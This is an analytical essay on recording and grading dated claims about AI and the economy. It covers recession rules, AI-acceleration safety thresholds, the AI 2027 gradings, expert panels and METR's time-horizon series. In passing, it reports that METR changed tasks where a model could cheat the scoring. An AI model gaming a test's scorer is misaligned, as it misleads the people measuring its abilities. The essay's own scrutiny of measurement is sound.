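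Both strong readings may be of this kind. The lab says that capital's share of income, and the share of software and R&D in business assets, continue their "historical upward trend". If the lab had extended each trend to 2026 instead of stopping it at 2010, a series that merely continued its trend would fall in the middle of the simulated range and read neutral.

The lab chose the fixed level deliberately, for serious reasons. Against an extended trend, an indicator that had been falling for years could score as evidence just by falling more slowly. A capital share that rose steadily towards 100 percent would never score, although that is the change the tracker exists to detect. The fixed level is the right comparison for asking whether the economy is coming to depend less on labour, but the extended trend is better for asking whether generative AI has changed anything. The lab could publish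 both readings.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Stanford's productivity indicators were still neutral in August. If one of them turns mild next year, that change will not show whether the Fed economists were right.

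### A recession rule that gave a false alarm

The Sahm rule is one of the simplest and best-known rules for reading economic data. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. Applied to past data, it signalled every US recession since 1970 within a few months of the start.

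On 2 August 2024 the government reported an unemployment rate of 4.3 percent for July. That put the three-month average at 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above a low of 3.6, which triggered the rule. No recession followed, and the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm said at the time that she did not think a recession had begun. Immigration had enlarged the workforce, and people still looking for work count as unemployed, so the rate had risen without the wave of layoffs that usually comes with a recession.

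Her explanation was probably correct, but the rule did not account for a growing workforce. Because she had published an exact number five years earlier, nobody could dispute that the rule had given a false alarm, and economists could look for the flaw. A forecaster who had only warned that rising unemployment was "worrying" could have claimed success whatever happened.

Researchers could check the rule against eight recessions between 1970 and 2020. Stanford's data, by contrast, begin in the 1990s and contain no economic transformation, so the lab can estimate how often its indicators would give a false alarm but not how reliably they would detect a transformation.

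### When the CDC changed how it rated the epidemic

Officials can also replace a rule for reading figures while the figures are still coming in. From mid-2021, the CDC rated the spread of COVID-19 in each American county by new cases and the share of tests that were positive. It advised everyone to wear masks indoors where transmission was "substantial" or "high". In late February 2022, more than 95 percent of counties were in those two categories.

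On 25 February the CDC introduced "community levels", which relied mainly on hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. It now advised indoor masks for everyone only in counties where the level was high, about 37 percent of them. More than 70 percent of Americans lived in the other counties. Infections had not changed overnight. A county with 150 new cases per 100,000 people in a week was high under the old rule, but the new rule also required at least 20 new admissions per 100,000 or COVID-19 patients in 15 percent of its beds.

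The CDC had good reasons for the switch. Vaccination and earlier infections meant that a smaller share of cases led to severe illness, and people who tested at home often did not report the result. Critics replied that hospital admissions lag infections, so counties would be warned late. Many also noticed that the switch came just after several governors had announced the end of their mask rules and four days before the president was due to address Congress. The agency kept publishing the old transmission ratings, which hospitals continued to use, so anyone could compare the two maps. It would have had a stronger answer to the critics if it had said in 2021 what level of immunity would lead it to stop relying on case counts.

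### Fixing the trend for faster AI progress

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also have to choose a baseline. Several have promised extra safeguards if AI begins to speed up its own development, but they define the trigger differently. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying how much is substantial or which years are historical. OpenAI's is more exact and applies when a model helps to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so for several months.

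Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one rule that could cover the companies' different wordings. It would apply when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress by a company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ years between the releases

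They insist that the trend should come from a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, because a baseline that moves with the data can make even enormous acceleration look normal. Suppose progress speeds up by half every year. An analyst who compares each year with the one before will always find that progress is 1.5 times faster, while one who compares each year with the first will find it about five times faster after four years (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1).

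Anterola and colleagues try the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. Their baseline is the slope between two older Claude models, about 16 points a year. The rate for Mythos was therefore about 2.7 times the baseline, well short of the rule's threshold of five.

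They proposed fitting a line to all of a company's scores within a fixed period, but in this example they draw it between two models. Anthropic released the later model in February 2025, after both proposed periods had ended. The verdict probably still holds, because Mythos would have crossed the threshold only if the baseline had been below 9 points a year. In a closer case, the choice of models could change the verdict.

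Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy compared progress with the 2018–2024 period, but the April 2026 version compares it with the rate the company would expect if AI had not contributed significantly to the research. The newer comparison is better for judging whether AI is speeding up research, since progress can also speed up when a company buys more computers. But outsiders cannot look up the expected rate, and Anthropic could revise it after seeing the scores.

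Even with a fixed trend, a company could affect the result through its release dates. Suppose a new model scores 25 points more than the last one, and the trend is 16.4 points a year. If the company releases the model after 100 days, progress is 5.6 times the trend rate and the rule applies. If it waits another 15 days, the figure falls to 4.8 and the rule no longer applies. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company. Companies do not always publish that date, so this may require outside auditors.

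## Tying a dated claim to a series

Anterola and colleagues could test a new model because their rule names an index, a baseline and a multiple. Most public claims about AI come with none of these. An executive gives an interview, newspapers repeat the number, and the statistics office goes on publishing its figures as before. The makers of trackers follow quantities, so anyone who wants to revisit a claim needs a separate record that joins the two. It has seven fields:

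- the claim, in its author's words
- the date the author made it
- the series that will test it
- the threshold the series has to reach
- the vintage of the series that counts
- the day of judgement
- the judge

People can fill these in most fairly while the claim is new, because nobody yet knows which series or threshold would help their side.

### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In an interview published by the news site Axios on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and, within one to five years, "spike unemployment to 10-20%" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The middle column below shows one reasonable way to complete the record.

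| Field | Entry | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and unemployment at 10–20 percent | How likely "could" is |
| Date | 28 May 2025 | – |
| Series | US unemployment rate, from the monthly household survey | Which series counts entry-level white-collar jobs |
| Threshold | Three-month average of 10 percent or more | How long the rise must last, and whether AI must be the cause |
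| Vintage | The rates as first published | Everything |
| Day of judgement | Release of the May 2030 figures, in June 2030 | Whether the rise must start or peak within five years |
| Judge | A labour economist acceptable to Amodei and to a critic | Everything |

The first field is imperfect because the reporters paraphrased Amodei. He repeated the forecast often enough that nobody doubts he made it, but a judge deciding what "could" meant would be interpreting the reporters' word. If Amodei thought the chance was one in five, it would hardly count against him if the forecast had not come true by 2030.

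Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and a similar shock before 2030 would push the rate past the threshold even if AI had no effect. The record could therefore add a second condition, for example that unemployment must have risen most in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The two halves of the claim also need separate verdicts. About 170 million Americans are working or looking for work, so raising unemployment from 4.2 percent, the rate in May 2025, to 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people. Losing half the entry-level office jobs would do that on its own only if there were at least 20 million of them and nobody who lost one found other work or stopped looking. No official series counts entry-level office jobs, so a judge would need a substitute, such as payroll figures for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

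So far unemployment has hardly moved. It was 4.3 percent in January 2026. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment (Fortune, 2026). In October the writer Benjamin Todd still saw no large effect on employment, though his article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) otherwise argued that forecasters had been too cautious. These readings rule out the fastest version of the claim, in which the rise is complete after a year. They are weak evidence about 2030, because unemployment took only 18 months to go from 5 to 10 percent in 2008–09.

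According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei has changed his account of what AI will do to office work. The new account should get its own record and date, and the old record should stay open until 2030.

### A bet that could turn on the vintage

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon tied their opposing forecasts to a data series when they registered a wager on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to bring a productivity boom, bet that US productivity growth in private business outside farming "will average over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon, who expects growth to stay slow, bet that it would not. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a colleague of Brynjolfsson's, quotes the sentence that sets these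 terms, which specifies the series, the threshold and the period but not the vintage of the data.

The 1.8 percent line is well placed. Productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026), and by 2.7 percent in 2024 alone, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). In mid-2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth since the end of 2019 at 1.8 percent after rounding. Growth has been a little faster since then, and output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The payroll correction of February 2026 also lowered the count of jobs, and so presumably of hours worked, which raises output per hour. The average is now probably near 2 percent, which puts Brynjolfsson slightly ahead, though his colleague says he is not yet claiming victory.

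Suppose the average is exactly 2 percent for the six and a half years to the third quarter of 2026, and growth then falls back to the 1.5 percent of the 2010s for the remaining three and a quarter:

(6.5 × 2.0 + 3.25 × 1.5) ÷ 9.75 ≈ 1.83

Brynjolfsson wins. Suppose a later payroll correction then adds 0.5 percent to the number of jobs, the size of the 2026 correction but in the opposite direction. If output and hours per job stay the same, the level of productivity at the end of 2029 falls by about 0.5 percent. That lowers average annual growth over the 9.75 years by 0.05 points to 1.78 percent, so Gordon wins.

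The first estimate for the last quarter of 2029 should appear early in 2030. The payroll count that covers that quarter will not enter the official series until February 2031, and output figures can change for years afterwards. If the two men use the first estimate, they will know the result soon, but a measurement error may decide it. If they use "the latest figures", the loser can always ask to wait for another revision. They could instead use the figures as they stand on 1 April 2031, which would include the payroll correction and make the result final.

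A win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI caused the growth, because the terms of the bet cover growth from any source. Federal Reserve staff traced the recent pickup to factors older than generative AI.

### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman within about three years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the writers said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people a hypothesis to examine.

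In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own story's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions, with 1 meaning that reality had kept up with the story and 0.5 that it had moved half as fast. For example, the story had the leading company's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third of what the story predicted.

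| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last outcome comes from Todd, who made his comparison in October.

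Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, averaging within categories first and then across them. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. They preferred categories because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what the models can do. That argument is sensible, and they did not choose the method to flatter their story, since it made the story look less accurate. But during 2025 they had also pushed their own forecasts to later dates, which the lower figure fits better. If they had published the weights along with the story, readers could rule out that the newer forecasts influenced the choice.

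Another score depends on whether the claim is the chart published with the story or the forecasting model that the group had meant to plot. METR's time horizons had grown at 66 percent of the pace in the chart, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace in the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. A judge working from a record would have to use the chart, because that is what readers saw in 2025.

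*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the story again in the summer and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Since the first grading, the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions as out of date. The dropped predictions included the one for SWE-bench, which was one of the worst misses, so the measured pace would have risen even if AI progress had not sped up. The group announced these changes, and old predictions are less informative about the current pace. It could still have graded the original list alongside the new one, as a statistics office reports both versions for a time when it changes a definition.

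It has also moved its dates in both directions. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the reason was new data showing that time horizons were doubling faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The update does not separate the two effects, but anyone could do so by changing one input at a time in the group's public forecasting model.

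In the summer the group decided that its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supplementary documents had implied an allowance for political delays, and the group edited them to match. The new condition makes the forecasts clearer, but a forecast will no longer count as wrong if its date passes because governments slowed AI down. A judge should therefore apply the condition only to forecasts made after the change.

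### Asking the same question again

Survey researchers keep question wording fixed so that they can measure changes of opinion. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, and almost all its questions matched those of 2016 and 2022. The median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and a change of wording cannot explain the shift.

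Forecasts might change between surveys because each survey reached a different set of researchers in a fast-growing field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the first survey to return to the same respondents, whose forecasts of human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2019. The results also depend on the analysis. Respondents give a few years and probabilities, and in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that turning these into one curve takes judgement, both in fitting a distribution to each answer and in combining the distributions.

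The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) keeps both its question wording and its panel fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run monthly surveys until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will rank on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of respondents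 stayed within a point of their old answer, while 15 percent went up and 11 percent went down by more than a point. If the institute had surveyed a new sample each time, it could not have told a small shift in many people's views from a change in who replied.

AI has progressed faster than the panel's nearer forecasts implied. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best model's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes while people were still answering. In an early wave, only 23 percent of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and by Todd's account the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd, a panel member who had been more optimistic than most, had not expected that score until about 2030. AI researchers outside the panel were further off on a harder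 question. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades an earlier tournament that the institute held in 2022. By the time of grading, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On four questions about AI test results, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, so accurate forecasts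 of next year's benchmarks are poor evidence of who is right about those risks.

Fixed wording does not help if people misreport the question. LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be nearly certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario, so the answer does not give the probability of rapid progress. Outside readers noticed the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected both its report and its summary.

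The institute also compared LEAP's forecast with Amodei's. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, versus 6.8 percent if the earlier trend continued. That gap is large, about 4.5 percent fewer jobs than on trend, but the forecast covers all white-collar jobs, while Amodei's figures cover entry-level jobs and the unemployment rate. Naming a data series for each forecast would have shown that the two cannot be scored on the same day from the same table.

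### When nobody will work without AI

A claim that AI makes people faster needs a comparison with people working without it. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In July, METR reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Fortune reported that the programmers had expected AI to speed them up.

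METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). But more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

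Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR believes that developers had become faster since early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

One participant admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take ten hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5 percent. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20 percent. If the developer withholds the first task from the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent, about a quarter of the saving across all ten.

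The missing tasks are mostly the ones where AI helps most, so such a trial understates the speed-up. A clear speed-up would therefore be good evidence against the claim that AI slows developers down, but a small one could not refute the claim that AI doubles their speed. The refusals do not settle the question either, since the developers in the first trial also believed that AI helped them.

METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, required tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from picking tasks but give them more reason to refuse to take part. In May 2026 METR published a survey instead, in which technical staff judged themselves about twice as valuable to their employers with AI, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. That figure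 should not go into the same series as the trial results.

Anyone recording a claim of this kind should therefore set an early date for judging it, while some workers are still willing to work without AI, and say what happens if the comparison fails. They could declare the claim void, or name a fallback measure and the direction in which it is likely to err. Otherwise METR's July 2025 result will remain the last reliable estimate, and people will keep quoting it after the tools it measured are gone.

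### Who should do the grading

People who grade their own predictions know what they meant, and they are sometimes strict with themselves. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which its makers grade in public under published rules. Outsiders grade claims that the people who made them never revisit. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026) tracks the most prominent predictions about AI. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the 2024 essay of the same name, which argued that AI would match people by 2027.

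| Forecasts | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | Its makers | 33 hits, 13 partial, 23 misses |
| Eleven loud predictions | AI Forecast Ledger | 1 hit, 4 misses, 6 open |
| *Situational Awareness* | An outside writer | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early |

This doesn't show that the report's makers forecast better than the people in the ledger, because the makers chose predictions that could resolve within a year, while the ledger's editors chose ones that had attracted attention, often because they were extreme. Todd's finding that almost everybody underestimated AI also depends on which predictions are selected. In a survey for 2025, forecasters expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model got 81. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

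Outside judges also have to interpret claims. The ledger's editors marked Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code as missed, but the verdict could change if the claim covered only code written at AI companies. Judges can have a stake in the subject, too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the superforecasting company Good Judgment objected that one of the institute's summaries made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment was defending its own business, but readers could check its complaint against the report.

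On this evidence, the best arrangement is for two people who disagree to agree on the wording, as Brynjolfsson and Gordon did, and for a third person to judge. Where no opponent is available, a good substitute is to list in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, as the scorecard on *Situational Awareness* does.

### What is easy to measure

Records like these favour claims about numbers. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2021 and finds that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly failed. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its leading AI efforts by mid-2026, but they still compete. The group concedes this miss in its summer update, but the 70 to 90 percent figure doesn't include it because that figure covers only numerical predictions. Nardo argues that politics, economics and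 culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so a forecaster's record on benchmarks will become a weaker guide.

Tying a claim to a number doesn't help if the number is a poor measure. The worst numerical miss in the summer grading was on public salience (how much AI is on people's minds), which the group had tied to one survey that showed no increase. The group thinks AI has plainly become more salient and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, but it probably would not have looked for one if the survey had shown an increase.

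A panel can settle some claims better than a series can. Specialists could decide on a set date whether China has merged its AI laboratories, and LEAP will use a panel vote to settle its question about rapid progress. Panelists may be biased, and Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people exploit loopholes in the terms of questions on public forecasting platforms. Even so, a panel named in 2025 is harder to influence than a survey replaced in 2026. Scorekeepers can also publish how many of an author's claims had no series to test them, so that readers don't mistake a high score on benchmark claims for a high score on all claims.

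## Tracking AI capability when models outgrow the tests

Several claims about AI that are tied to specific dates depend on METR's time horizons, including the chart in *AI 2027* and LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026. These claims can be checked only if the series still works when those dates arrive. A benchmark may saturate before then, whereas a household employment survey keeps working however many people find jobs.

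Tests also fail to distinguish between very weak models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one will both score 0 percent. Any one test separates models only within a limited range of ability, and leading models passed through MMLU's range in about three years. A tracker meant to run for longer has to connect tests that cover different ranges. To do this, METR times people on every task, Epoch AI compares models tested on several benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis starts a new numbered index when the old one gets too easy.

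### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using a suite of 170 tasks. They wrote 66 that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining seven are research engineering problems of about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

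METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If nobody finished a task, or METR had nobody try it, a researcher estimates its length. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or failure.

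The time a task takes people only measures its difficulty. METR explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works alone for two hours, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

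odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50 percent chance. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 25 percent at four-hour tasks. The odds are 9 and 1/3, so

(h ÷ 15)^β = 9 and (h ÷ 240)^β = 1/3

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 27, so the slope β is about 1.19 and the horizon h is about 95 minutes, although the model attempted no task of that length. The model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 30 minutes. With more than a hundred tasks, no curve fits every result exactly, so METR's software computes the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

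A model with a 95-minute horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at 95-minute tasks. That rate reflects how many of the tasks it can do more than its chance of success on any one of them, because models often get the same result each time they try a task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

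METR also times people who are new to the problem. Kwa and colleagues tested models on some of METR's own programming tasks and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on such tasks as the staff who maintained the code. A one-hour task in the suite may therefore take someone who knows the project only a few minutes.

### Seventy-three new tasks

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the series. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat the scoring. The suite now had 228 tasks. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It left out most of the others because companies had withdrawn them, they would have needed different tools to run, or they had been far from the best when they came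 out.

METR published the old and new horizons side by side. The version 1.1 figures below are from January, before the March correction.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

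Although the models had not changed, the horizons of the older ones fell and those of the newer ones rose between versions 1.0 and 1.1, so the trend became steeper. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, 21 months later, the horizon doubled about four times in version 1.0 and almost six times in version 1.1. Across all models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about sevenfold.

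METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It still considers the new suite better, and it probably is, since it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

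METR warns against dismissing the difference between the two doubling times as noise because their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals allow for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so sampling error should have changed the result less than the intervals imply.

METR spliced its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones to calculate the trend since 2019. The doubling time was 196 days in both versions. Version 1.1 supports both an enthusiast's claim that progress is faster and a sceptic's claim that the long-run trend did not change.

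In August 2026, METR's own page still explained what a horizon means using GPT-5's version 1.0 estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes, although the version 1.1 estimate announced in January was more than an hour longer.

### Readings near the edge of the suite

In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the larger suite as already nearly saturated and said that it would have to design longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had just received an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, though the suite contained no task longer than about 30 hours.

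Near the edge of the test's range, the estimate depends heavily on how steep the curve is, because few tasks are long enough to show where success drops below half. If a model passes 95 percent of 15-minute tasks and 60 percent of eight-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 13.9 hours. If the same model passed 99 percent of the 15-minute tasks and still 60 percent of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon would be 11.2 hours. Its score would fall even though it had become more reliable, because the steeper curve reaches 50 percent sooner.

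The same thing happened with real data. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again, and the horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. The mistake that METR corrected in March affected horizons by changing the slope, too. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, a common way to steady estimates, and this made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task for strong models and at a shorter one for weak models, so the mistake also exaggerated progress a little.

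After fixing this, METR tested other choices that an equally careful analyst might have made.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | Opus 4.6 falls from 11h 59m to 7h 11m |
| Treat all tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | Down 10–15% for recent models |
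| Allow for errors in the human times | Down about 30% for the best models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

Leaving out the public tasks has the largest measured effect, because of a handful of research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. On another, the success rate rose from one in four with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. A large gain on published tasks can suggest that the company trained its model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR thinks the model is simply good at that kind of optimisation problem.

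All four changes lower the figure for the best model because of errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest will tend to be ones whose length METR overstated. An analyst who wanted AI to look less capable could pick any row of the table and defend it. METR published the alternatives and said that most of them stay within its confidence intervals. It also reported that a version with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than its own method. In August its page still described a separate curve for each model, so METR had not yet adopted the better method. Changing the headline method for every slight improvement would create a break in the series each time,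 so saving such changes for the next numbered version is a sensible compromise.

In May, METR added a warning to its chart about readings above 16 hours. The warning is more useful than a wide confidence interval alone, since people quote the estimate and leave out the interval. A stricter alternative would be to publish only "more than 16 hours" for any model beyond that point.

### The update of November 2026

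On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version with a harder task suite. METR still scores models on tasks whose difficulty it expresses in human working time. It estimates that the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Kinniment and colleagues document how they estimated difficulty and timed people, and add robustness checks and diagnostics of the time horizons.

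*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It cites the news site The Information for its main results. The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If that pace holds, models will be able to finish tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and put that point between late 2028 and early 2031.

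Both articles give the doubling time in the original plot as about four months, but the original paper's figure was seven. Four months is close to version 1.1's figure for models released since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like almost no change from four months, but nearly twice the pace of seven. Readers can resolve the discrepancy from the published versions, but only if they look up which version each figure came from.

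Newsroom America reports that models did less well on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a frequent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

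Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI compared several measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three, which were concentrated in those two subjects. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR's original suite consisted entirely of tasks that software could score, so it measured AI mainly where AI was improving fastest. Adding judgement tasks makes the tracker more representative but also changes what it measures, so readers need separate results for each kind of task to see how much of any change in the trend comes from the new mix.

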